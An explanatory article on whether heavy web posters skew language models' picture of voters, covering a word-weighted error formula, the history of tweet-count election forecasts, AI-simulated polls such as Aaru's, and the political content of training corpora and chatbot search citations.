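# Heavy web posters and language models' picture of elections and public opinion

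## How online text becomes a model's view of the public

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write by predicting what comes next in text that people have written. Much of that text comes from the public web, where a small and politically unusual minority writes most of the posts about politics. A model that learns from those posts might therefore misjudge the rest of the public.

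Heavy posters are the small share of users who write most of the public text on a platform. A representational skew is a mismatch between the people whose views appear in a body of text, or in a model's answers, and the population as a whole. A skew in the posts may not reappear in the model, because several stages of training, and often a web search, come between the posts and a chatbot's answers about voters. Any of these steps can remove a skew or add a new one.

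### From posts to answers

Developers start by gathering a corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, news, forum threads and computer code. They filter it and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program checks which one did. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the true token, so it is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty over the whole corpus.

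That average is taken over tokens rather than people. Someone who wrote four thousand posts about immigration contributes all of them, unless the developers' filters drop some, while someone who votes in every election but has never posted contributes nothing.

A language model predicts text in context, so it can learn what Republicans write even from a corpus with too many Democrats in it. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 posts whose writers begin by calling themselves Republicans, and 700 of them go on to favour a tariff while 300 oppose it. The model with the lowest average penalty will give "favour" a probability of 0.7 after such an opening, whether the corpus contains 1,000 posts by Democrats or 10,000. Where the prompt gives no clue about the writer, the best prediction is the mix across all writers, which gives heavy posters weight in proportion to how many posts they write. Even with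 context, the model learns from the Republicans who post, and they may differ from the ones who do not.

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) proposes that researchers can use the link a model learns between people's traits and their likely choices to reconstruct how groups vote. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) starts from a similar idea, that news articles, social media posts and opinion pieces may leave patterns of public sentiment in a model. Both ideas are hypotheses about what models learn in pretraining, and later comparisons with surveys and elections help test them.

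Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not consistently answer questions. Given a question about abortion, it may produce a forum reply, a blank questionnaire or a second question, since all of these follow such questions somewhere on the web.

Post-training consists of the later, smaller stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Staff and contractors write example answers, and the model trains on them. People or another model then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. When people do the rating, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Like the heavy posters, the raters are a small group, but a different one, and they follow guidelines that the company writes.

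Many chatbots can also search the web when they answer. The system runs a query and adds the pages it finds to the model's input, without changing the model's internal numbers. Writers at Harvard's Ash Center expect this to help simulated opinion research, because the software could look up the news that a given group of people sees before it answers as one of them. Their example sources include Google, The New York Times, Fox News and Reddit. Searching Reddit may well expose the model to heavy posters again after training has finished.

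### Own answers, simulated respondents and forecasts

Researchers collect three kinds of output to study "what the model thinks of voters," and each must be judged by its own standard, though people often speak of them as one thing.

When a researcher asks a model "Should the federal government raise the minimum wage?" without giving it an identity to adopt, the reply is the model's own answer. This question has no correct answer in the way that a question about a date does, so the researcher can only ask whose answers the reply resembles and how far that group is from the population as a whole.

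A simulated respondent, also called a "silicon sample" or "synthetic respondent", is a model told to answer as a person with a stated age, sex, party and so on. For example, a prompt might read: "You are a 52-year-old Republican woman who lives in a suburb in Ohio. Should the federal government raise the minimum wage?" Researchers compare the model's answers with those of real women who fit that description. To make a simulated poll, a firm repeats the prompt with thousands of profiles and adds up the replies.

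A forecast answers a question such as "Who will win Ohio's Senate race next month, and by how many points?" and can be checked against the official count. A fair test is out-of-sample, meaning that the model is trained and asked before the outcome exists. Otherwise, the model may already have had access to the result.

A model can do badly on one of these and well on another. Its own answers may sit to the left of the public because raters preferred them that way, while it still gives sensible replies when told to be a Republican. It may forecast that Wyoming will vote Republican without any grasp of opinion in Wyoming, because past results and published polls are all over the news and encyclopaedias, which heavy posters did not write. The reverse also happens. A simulation may come close to the average answer in a survey and miss the margin in a close race, as some did in 2026, when, in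 a test on 14 Senate contests, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* put the typical error of synthetic data above that of polling averages. (Verasight sells surveys of real people.)

An implicit belief is a view of the electorate that a researcher can work out from a model's answers, although the model never gives it directly. Suppose a model answering as women backs a candidate 60% of the time, and answering as men 48% of the time. If women make up 52% of voters, those answers imply about 54% support overall (0.52 × 60 + 0.48 × 48). Asked outright, the same model might forecast a tie. The weighted average is a simple case of post-stratification, which estimates opinion within each population group and then averages the groups by their true size.

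### Simulated polls reach the news

In spring 2026 the difference between simulated and real respondents became a public matter. On 19 March Axios published *Olivia Walton* (2026), an interview with the founder of a maternal-health centre at the think tank Heartland Forward. In it, Axios reported "new findings" by a firm named Aaru that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses". Aaru is a start-up that simulates the public with AI, and it had interviewed nobody. In an editor's note, Axios later said it had updated the story "to note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm", but it kept the sentence about a majority of people.

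Heartland Forward's own release made it easy to mistake simulated answers for a survey of real people. It was titled *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) and referred throughout to "Americans" and "respondents". It reported that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious problem, and that nearly 60% of respondents say they or someone close to them has had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. The respondents were simulated, so they had no such experiences to report. Readers learned only at the end that Aaru works by "simulating thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data", followed by a claim that its approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to bias. Elsewhere, Heartland Forward called the method "simulation-based polling". On 31 March, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) repeated the 88% as the nonprofit's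 figure for Americans.

The majority that Axios reported was thin, at 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses. A three-point skew in the simulation would be enough to turn it into a minority, and simulating more people would not reveal the error. When 50+1 (2026), a site that averages polls, announced that it would exclude such data, it explained that synthetic respondents, whether 500 or 50,000, are draws from the same model and add no new information about the public. Weatherby and Recht, in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, called the findings "made up". In July the same Heartland Forward project commissioned a survey of 1,001 real registered voters, covered in Axios' *Poll* (2026), and 77% said that maternal health in America needs to improve. The survey's wording and population both differed from Aaru's, so it cannot be used to judge how accurate the March simulation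 was.

Aaru is not the only company in this business. According to 50+1, a company called Simile raised $100 million in February 2026 to predict human behaviour, and the survey firm Qualtrics began letting clients combine human and synthetic panels the next month. Sellers also offer simulated focus groups to political campaigns. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that parties might use these groups for internal brainstorming but should not use them to decide on an alliance or to learn how voters make sense of politics. In the same programme, Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University worried that leaders would ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer back to the public. If the model's picture leans towards heavy posters, the public would hear those posters' views again from its leaders.

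The polling profession has responded mostly by restricting its terminology. In June 2026, members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) to define respondents as human beings and to reserve "poll" and "survey" for data that come primarily from them. Researchers who include AI-generated cases must now identify them. Courtney Kennedy, who directs survey methods at Pew Research Center, explained the underlying objection in the center's *Q&A* (2026). She said that polls exist to ask real people for their views, and that this would remain true even if AI learned to imitate the answers well.

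Direct use of chatbots by voters is a smaller channel so far. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, in which 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. About half of US adults use chatbots for something, so this is roughly one user in six. In a May survey for Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of registered voters said they planned to seek political information from chatbots, and the firm expected many more to see AI answers through Google Search.

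*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that 5% to 18% of queries in his two datasets were political, and that requests for facts far outnumbered requests for judgement. The skew in who posts online does not affect facts such as a polling place's opening hours. It matters more when someone asks a chatbot what "people" want, and most of all when a campaign or a newspaper pays for the answer.

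### Four explanations for a skewed answer

Heavy posters are only one possible reason a model gets the public wrong. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, by a task force of survey researchers (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), attributes simulated answers to a mixture of the user's prompt, patterns from training text that is not necessarily representative, and post-training. Missing information is another possible cause of error.

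The explanation behind the opening question is that pretraining text is skewed. If so, a base model should already show the skew, its answers should lean towards the views of the people who post most, and changing the text should change the answers. Only the last result would come close to proof, since a base model might resemble heavy posters for some other reason.

Post-training would instead show up as a difference between a base model and the assistant that developers build from it. Tests of finished chatbots alone cannot separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, because a tuned model carries both. The research that *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* reviews seems to fit a post-training explanation but does not establish it. In that research, models tuned on human feedback came closest to the views of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, and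 most of the conversational models in a comparison of 24 gave left-of-centre responses.

The question format can also affect the results. A model forced to choose between "agree" and "disagree" will pick one even if it has no stable tendency either way, and may pick the other when the options are swapped. Some of its apparent political lean would then come from the questionnaire. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (Porter, 2026), an article for campaign professionals, cites a study whose simulated results changed when the researchers adjusted the prompt, and changed again when they repeated the study after a model update. This instability weakens any single measurement, but it does not rule out a lean that persists when researchers average over many wordings.

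Missing or outdated information is the least political of the four sources of error. Pretraining text stops at some date, so a model without web access has no information about a candidate who entered the race later or a scandal from last week. These errors should mostly concern recent changes and shrink once the model can search, whereas errors caused by who writes the text should persist. The two sources are harder to separate for people who never post, because their views are missing from both old and new crawls of the web.

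## Why the amount of text on one side is not its share of the public

The share of words that support a proposal, out of everything a country's residents have posted about it, is an average of their opinions weighted by how much each person wrote. Its error as an estimate of public support has an exact formula, which holds whatever people's reasons for posting. A language model doesn't necessarily make the same error, but the formula gives the size of the skew in the text it learns from.

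### Averaging by words instead of people

Give every person two numbers. One, x, is 1 if the person supports proposal A and 0 if not. The other, w, is the amount of text the person writes about A. True support is the plain average of x. The share of the text that favours A is the average of w × x divided by the average of w. Subtracting true support from that share gives:

error = (average of w × x − average of w × average of x) ÷ average of w

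The part in brackets is the covariance of w and x, which is positive when people who write more tend to support A. A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, so:

error = (correlation between w and x) × (standard deviation of w ÷ average of w) × (standard deviation of x)

The middle factor is the relative spread of posting, which is zero if everyone writes the same amount and grows as fewer people write more of the text. Concentration alone causes no error, because the three factors multiply. If 1% of users wrote nearly everything but held the same mix of views as everyone else, the correlation, and therefore the error, would be zero.

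In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 people support A. One hundred heavy posters write 90% of the text, and 70 of them support A.

| | People | Supporters of A | Share of all text | Text favouring A, as a share of all text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy posters | 100 | 70 | 90% | 63.0% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 430 | 10% | 4.8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 100% | 67.8% |

The text is 67.8% in favor of a proposal that divides the population evenly, an error of 17.8 points. If the average person writes one post, each heavy poster writes nine and everyone else writes a ninth of one, so the standard deviation of posting volume is 2.67 times its mean. Opinion, coded as 1 for support and 0 for opposition, has a standard deviation of 0.5. The error is the product of these two numbers and the correlation between posting volume and opinion. The correlation is therefore only 0.13, since 0.133 × 2.67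 × 0.5 = 0.178, and posting volume accounts for less than 2% of the variation in opinion.

A random sample of n people from an evenly divided population typically misses by 0.5 ÷ √n, which is 17.8 points when n is about 8. For this question, everything that 1,000 people wrote is therefore about as informative as asking eight of them at random. A million people with the same habits would write a thousand times as much, but the error would still be 17.8 points.

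Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived the same kind of identity for datasets that cover only part of a population. If the data include a fraction f of the people, the error is the correlation between being in the data and holding the opinion, times √((1 − f) ÷ f), times the standard deviation of the opinion. The posting formula reduces to this when everyone writes one post or none. Meng also gives a version for weighted samples, which becomes the posting formula when the data cover everyone and each person's weight is the amount they write.

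Meng applied the identity to the 2016 US presidential election. He used a large online survey to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and giving an answer. With a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. In a tied race, those 2.3 million answers would show Trump at 47.5%, although the usual margin of error for that many answers is 0.06 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same method to a 2024 election poll. No correlation was larger than 0.01, yet the effective sample size fell by more than 99% in the biggest states.

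Meng points out that nobody can estimate this correlation from the dataset itself, because everyone in it responded. Web text has the same limitation. A researcher can compare frequent posters with occasional ones, but people who never post leave no text, so finding out whether they differ from posters requires an outside benchmark such as a survey or an election result.

### Tweet counts as election forecasts

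Around 2010 several research groups had such a benchmark and drew an optimistic conclusion from it. For *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (2010), Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues collected about 104,000 tweets that mentioned parties or politicians before Germany's federal election of September 2009. Each party's share of mentions matched its share of the vote to within 1.65 points on average, close to the accuracy of the polls. About 4% of users had written more than 40% of the messages. Tumasjan and colleagues were surprised that these users had not tilted the result, and suggested that the number of participants had made Twitter more representative. Under the formula, the match could also mean that the correlation happened to be near zero for these parties in these weeks.

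Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, showed that the match between parties' shares of tweets and their shares of votes depended heavily on which parties were counted. Using tweets they had collected and the same six parties, they got an average error of 1.51 points. When they added the Pirate Party, a small party with a strong following online that had 34.8% of the mentions and 2.1% of the votes, the average error rose above 9 points. The error also depended on the dates. For the original six parties, it was 2.13 points if the count ran to election day and 3.34 if it covered only three days in mid-September.

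Daniel Gayo-Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, reviewed the literature in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (2012) and found no paper that had forecast an election before it took place. Researchers had reported after the vote that they could have predicted the result, and they seldom published failures. Gayo-Avello also objected that they ignored self-selection, since only politically active people tweet about politics, and he called the silent majority "a huge problem". His own analysis of the 2008 US election used tweets that overrepresented young city-dwellers, and it had Barack Obama winning every state, even Texas.

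A second review, Gayo-Avello's *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (2012), reports a test that he ran with Takis Metaxas and Eni Mustafaraj on six US races from 2010. Counting tweets and using software to score them as positive or negative each picked the winner in three of the six. In Kentucky the tweet count picked the right winner but missed the vote shares by an average of 39.6 points.

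Predicting votes from tweets worked no better at the next German election, in 2013. Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2017), in *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, found that parties' shares of mentions missed the result by 7 to 10 points on average, compared with about 1 point for polls and 3.6 for simply repeating the 2009 result. Counting only hashtags that praised a party was even less accurate. The AfD, a new Eurosceptic party, received about 40% of those hashtags but 4.7% of the vote, and just 1,010 users wrote all 24,845 of its favourable messages. Mentions also jumped on days with debates and controversies, while the polls barely moved. Jungherr and colleagues concluded that tweets measure attention to politics rather than support. People who predicted elections by counting tweets were therefore counting the wrong mix of people and treating each mention as a vote.

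### What people leave unsaid

Even if everyone wrote the same amount, text would still give a distorted picture, because people choose what to write about. They seldom mention what everyone takes for granted, and they write at length about the unusual. As a result, how often people describe something is a poor guide to how often it happens, a problem researchers call reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) cites an example from Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in which news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects people's tendency to leave out the obvious to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, by which speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. It found that writers name a colour less often for objects that have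 one typical colour than for objects that come in several.

Something similar probably happens with voters. A lifelong Democrat who switches to the Republicans has more to post about than someone who backs their usual party for the sixth time, and reporters seek out such switchers. The posting formula already captures part of this bias, because w counts words on one topic, and people with a grievance about that topic write more. The formula doesn't cover news stories about other people's votes, because it assumes that everyone's text expresses their own view.

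Larger models can overcome some reporting bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier studies had repeatedly found that small models exaggerate it. When Liu and colleagues asked much larger models, including GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects, the models avoided some of these errors. Opinion may be harder to infer, because many passages give indirect clues to an object's colour, but few give clues to what quiet voters think of a tariff unless somebody has asked them.

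### Why a model need not repeat the average

A model that returned only the average of its training text would make the tweet counters' mistake on a larger scale. But language models predict text in context, so they can avoid this if they learn to tell different kinds of writers apart.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an experiment with an invented encyclopaedia. One third of its authors believed one set of statements, one third believed another, and the rest asserted both. Andreas trained a small model on 10,000 short articles without labelling who wrote which. Halfway through an article, Andreas could identify the type of author from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas fixed that state to the average for one type, the model wrote like that type 89% of the time. Without this intervention, it produced the three types in nearly equal numbers,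 as in the corpus. If heavy posters had written most of the articles, most of the model's unprompted articles would presumably have sounded like theirs.

Andreas also describes an experiment on real text by Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the model came to track whether the reviewer liked the product and predicted this with 92% accuracy.

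How much this helps depends on where the skew lies. Suppose half of the 1,000 people are under 40, and 70% of them support A, compared with 30% of the over-40s. All 100 heavy posters are under 40 and support A at the same rate as others their age. Support for A is still 67.8% in the text as a whole, but it is 70% in the under-40s' text and 30% in the over-40s' text, matching the actual support in each group. A model that had learned both rates could answer accurately for each group, and averaging them by population would give 50%.

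Now suppose that age makes no difference, so that half of each age group supports A. The 100 heavy posters are again all under 40, and 70 of them support A. The text as a whole still shows 67.8% support. The under-40s' text shows 68.8% support, although their true support is 50%. Averaging the two age groups gives 59.4%, which leaves more than half of the error. Context corrects for one group writing more than another, but not for people with unusual views doing most of the writing within a group.

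Models also learn from text about public opinion, such as news reports of polls. One sentence giving a president's approval rating can give a model more information about the public than thousands of posts that praise or insult the president. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a good predictor of text has to represent the world around the writer as well as the writer, with nearby things in more detail than distant ones. If so, a model could have a fair picture of the electorate without copying any one author's view of it, though it may represent people who never write in less detail.

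### Where the distortion should be largest

If heavy posters shape a model's picture of the public, their influence should be strongest on questions that nobody has polled, where a model has little evidence except what people wrote. It should also pull answers towards the posters' views, so an error in the other direction needs a different explanation.

In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, simulated respondents came within about 4 points of real ones on approval of Trump but did badly on new and less polarised questions. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* notes that pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump approval. The questions differ in more than their polling history, however. Party membership predicts a person's view of Trump very well and predicts little about their answer to a question that does not divide the parties, so a model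 told each respondent's party can predict Trump approval more easily.

*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) compared two ways of getting survey figures from language models. On published surveys, asking directly what share of the population would choose each option was off by 6.3 points on average, while adding up the answers of simulated respondents was off by 12.4. Doudkin could not rule out that the models had learned the published results. For three demographic groups whose figures had not been published, neither method was more accurate than repeating the national result. Three groups is a small sample, but this is what we would expect if the models relied on published figures.

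The models did better in a stricter test. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before the 2026 Baltimore Area Survey began, so the model could not have seen the answers. Its predicted averages ranked the questions fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect ranking). Two statistical forecasts built from the previous year's survey alone reached only about 0.2, so the model evidently knew something about questions that had not yet been polled. But Bafna and colleagues had also given it the earlier answers of 1,271 real residents to 258 questions, which a chatbot asked what "people" think does not have. Most of the new questions were about everyday matters such as local businesses and travel, on which political posters have little influence.

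The distortion should also be larger for groups that write little. If half of a group posts equally and the rest not at all, the relative spread is 1. If only 2% post, it is 7, and the same correlation produces seven times the error. With opinion evenly divided and a correlation of 0.05, the error grows from 2.5 percentage points to 17.5. The correlation might be weaker in the quieter group, so a larger distortion is expected but not guaranteed.

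Morris's *Synthetic Sampling Report* found an average error of 8 points across demographic subgroups. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes errors of up to 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump and 30 points for a smaller group. The largest of these errors may be due largely to chance in the survey itself, which had 1,500 respondents. A group making up 1% of them would have 15 members, and a random sample of 15 has a margin of error of about 25 points. Small groups also do not necessarily write less per person. A direct test would rank groups by how much they write per person and compare those that pollsters report on equally often.

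## Who posts, and what the training corpora contain

To apply the posting formula to a real platform, researchers need to know how much each person posts and what that person thinks. Pew measured both on Twitter (now X) by asking survey respondents for their account names and collecting their tweets. This let its researchers link each tweet to a person whose party, age and opinions they already knew.

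### Who wrote the political tweets

Wojcik and Hughes (2019) found in *Sizing Up Twitter Users* that the most active 10% of users in their late-2018 sample wrote 80% of the tweets. The median user in that group tweeted 138 times a month, compared with twice a month for the median user in the other 90%. The sample came from a panel that the polling firm Ipsos recruits by random sampling. Of the 3,649 panel members who confirmed that they used Twitter, 2,791 gave valid account names.

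These heavy posters had nearly the same party makeup as other people on Twitter. About 61% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 60% of the rest. In each group, 64% said that black people are treated less fairly than white people. The groups differed by 5 points on immigration and 7 points on obstacles for women. Posting was extremely uneven, but its correlation with party was close to zero, so heavy posters added almost no partisan skew of their own. The skew came from who had an account, since only 52% of all US adults were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

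Hughes (2019), in *A small group of prolific users*, found that only 13% of tweets between June 2018 and June 2019 mentioned national politics, and that 6% of adults with public accounts wrote 73% of those tweets. The median user wrote none, and 69% of users wrote one at most. To be counted in the 6%, a user only had to tweet ten times in the year and mention national politics in at least a quarter of those tweets.

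More than half of this group (55%) called themselves very liberal or very conservative, compared with 28% of people who did not tweet about politics, and 64% rated the other party very coldly. A third had attended a political rally or event in the past year. Because the group included people from both ends of the scale, its tweets could represent the parties' supporters in roughly the right proportions but still make them look far more hostile to each other than they are.

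By the next presidential election, the partisan gap among heavy posters looked larger. Pew Research Center's *Differences in How Democrats and Republicans Behave on Twitter* (2020) followed 3,518 accounts from November 2019 to September 2020. The top 10% of users wrote 92% of the tweets. Of these users, 69% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 26% were Republicans or leaned Republican. The busiest tenth of Democrats typically tweeted 157 times a month, twice as often as the busiest tenth of Republicans. The samples differ, so the rise in the Democratic share from 61% to 69% may partly reflect who took part.

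The 2020 report also shows that Twitter users can differ from non-users in the same party, a skew that telling a model someone's party cannot correct. Among Democrats, 60% of those on Twitter called themselves liberal, compared with 43% of those not on it. Among Republicans, the share who were conservative was nearly the same for users (60%) and non-users (62%). A model that learned about each party from its members' tweets would therefore overestimate how liberal Democrats are, but get the share of conservatives among Republicans about right. Telling the model the person's age as well might help somewhat, because Democrats on Twitter were also much younger than other Democrats.

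### What has changed since 2020

The platform these studies describe has since changed. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) compares two rounds of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of randomly chosen US citizens, with 7,449 respondents after the 2020 election and 4,964 after the 2024 election. Respondents reported how often they post about politics, and Törnberg weighted each voter by that frequency to estimate which party's voters write the posts.

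On Twitter in 2020, the Democratic share of posts was about 45 points higher than the Republican share. By 2024, Republicans had a modest majority of posts on X, a swing of about 50 points. Users still leaned slightly Democratic, but many Democrats who kept visiting the site posted much less.

These estimates are rougher than Pew's because people reported their own posting and the weights are coarse. Someone who posts several times a day counts only ten times as much as someone in the lowest category of active posters, whereas the gap in Pew's tweet counts was nearly seventyfold. The 2024 figure must also depend on a fairly small number of very active respondents. Still, a 50-point swing is too large to be explained by rounding.

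Reddit, where users share links and comments in topic forums called subreddits, still has one of the largest Democratic leads of the platforms surveyed, though it has shrunk since 2020. The survey did not measure how often people post there. Users of the smaller platforms, which the survey groups together, have gone from leaning strongly Republican to leaning Democratic. Törnberg interprets this as Republicans leaving sites such as Truth Social for X while Democrats moved to Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads.

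The direction of the partisan skew varied by platform and year, but across platforms in both years, people with the widest gap between their feelings towards the two parties posted the most about politics. On X, this link grew stronger even as posting declined overall. The share of people using no social media rose by about 12 points among the over-65s and 7 points among those under 30. If posts on X were the main reason for a model's left lean, models trained on posts from 2024 should lean less to the left than models trained on posts from 2020, or even lean to the right.

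### How posts and links reach a corpus

Tweets are probably not the main way that heavy posters reach language models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists the text sources of seven models whose developers document them. One model's sources include Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News, and none of the models list Twitter as a source. Most of the text comes from general web crawls, which can pick up posts when other sites quote them. Reddit has had a larger, less direct influence through its links.

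Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, describe how OpenAI built WebText, the training corpus for GPT-2, one of the first widely known large language models. To get varied text of decent quality without judging pages itself, OpenAI collected the pages that Reddit users had linked to, kept those whose posts had at least three more upvotes than downvotes, and removed Wikipedia, which left about 8 million documents. Reddit users therefore chose the pages, though they did not write most of them. A 2013 survey found that US Reddit users were more often male, young and urban than other people. Jo and Gebru note that bots and careless voting also make upvotes a doubtful sign of quality.

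OpenAI did not release WebText, so other researchers rebuilt it as OpenWebText. Puri and Catanzaro (2019), in *Zero-shot Text Classification With Generative Language Models*, labelled each document in a corpus of this kind with the subreddits where its link had appeared. The largest source was r/politics, with 245,308 links, twice as many as r/worldnews, the second largest. The third largest was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, with 80,042. About half of the top fifteen subreddits were political. Puri and Catanzaro suggest that a filter for reputable outside links favours forums where people share news.

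The people who selected the links were therefore very interested in politics, but they were not all on one side. Together, r/The_Donald, r/Conservative and r/Libertarian supplied about 135,000 links, more than half as many as r/politics. And we can't infer what a page argues from the subreddit where it was linked, because people also link to articles to attack them.

They linked mostly to the work of professionals. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, found that 1% of the websites in OpenWebText supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and The Guardian had the largest shares, at 1.5% each, followed by The Washington Post, The New York Times and Reuters.

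WebText then influenced how later corpora were filtered. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and Reddit-linked pages from random web pages, then used it to favour pages that resembled the first group. Reddit users' choices in the 2010s therefore helped define "high quality" for a much larger crawl.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Articles from urban, wealthier and better-educated areas scored higher, but the effects were modest. A school's average score was one point higher for every 17 additional percentage points of college-educated adults in its area, and all the school and area traits together explained only 14% of the variation. Schools in Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher before adjustment for other traits.

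The subject and style of an article mattered more. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower, and a doubling in length added 9 points. If the filter treats other text the same way, it favours long, impersonal writing about elections over short personal posts, which would disadvantage both heavy and occasional posters and benefit journalists. But school newspapers are a special kind of writing, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to social media.

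Some ordinary posts survive the whole process. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind many corpora, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In their simulation, about 72% of comments remained after software reduced the pages to plain text. Filters then removed most of these pages, leaving about 7% of those with ordinary comments. The surviving comments enter a corpus with the article they appeared under, and the counts don't show how many came from the same few people.

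### Reddit in assistants' web searches

Posts can also reach a chatbot after training, when it searches the web. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) reports that Reddit has licensing deals with OpenAI and Google. It also reports that the marketing firm Profound counted over a billion citations from ten AI services in September and October 2025 and found that Reddit was the second most-cited platform, after YouTube. Reddit was the top source for the search engine Perplexity, with 6.3% of citations.

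Reddit's share of citations in ChatGPT's searches averaged 3.83% from 18 July to 7 August 2026, then fell to 0.52% within about a week, according to the tracking firm Promptwatch (Axios, *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations*, 2026). Promptwatch could not rule out a fault in its own data collection. Over the same period, Reddit citations fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and by 31% in its AI Mode.

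Academic counts also vary by product. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that social platforms and forums together received 0.1% of citations in OpenAI's Search GPT, 8.5% in Google's AI Overviews and 13.4% in ordinary Google results. The Search GPT figure is far below Promptwatch's earlier number for Reddit alone, so researchers' choice of questions evidently matters a great deal. Search GPT relied more on encyclopaedias and other reference sites, which received 27.3% of its citations. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), 8.8% of citations to the 25 most-cited sites went to social media sites including Reddit and YouTube, 15.2% to Wikipedia and about 33% to government sites.

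*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reports that news outlets make up 18.5% to 20.3% of citations in OpenAI's search models, a larger share than Reddit's, but only 7% to 9% in Perplexity's. These counts cover all sorts of questions, from travel to medicine. Reddit's share could be higher or lower when someone asks what voters think.

### Counting left and right in training data

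Ceron and colleagues, in a paper revised in 2026, examined the political content of training text. They used three models whose training data are public and barely overlap: OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, Falcon 2, and Pythia. They drew a uniform random sample of 200,000 documents from each corpus, or 500,000 from the largest, leaving out code and mathematics. They also included all of one smaller post-training set. Removing non-English text left between 145,000 and 474,000 documents per corpus.

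Two language models then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their instructions were to consider its vocabulary (such as "estate tax" or "death tax"), the policies it favours, and which side of an issue it leaves out. If only one model found a lean, the document counted as leaning. If they found opposite leans, the document received the second model's label.

| Corpus | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
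|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Example answers, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | Pairs of better and worse answers, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

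Only about one document in twenty in the pretraining corpora has a political lean, and left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by roughly two to one. Post-training data contain less politics but are much more one-sided. Some common topics in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mix centre on words such as "harmful", "stereotypes", "respect" and "request", which suggests that part of the mix's lean comes from examples of an assistant handling requests for offensive text. Developers assemble these examples, so heavy posters have little influence on them.

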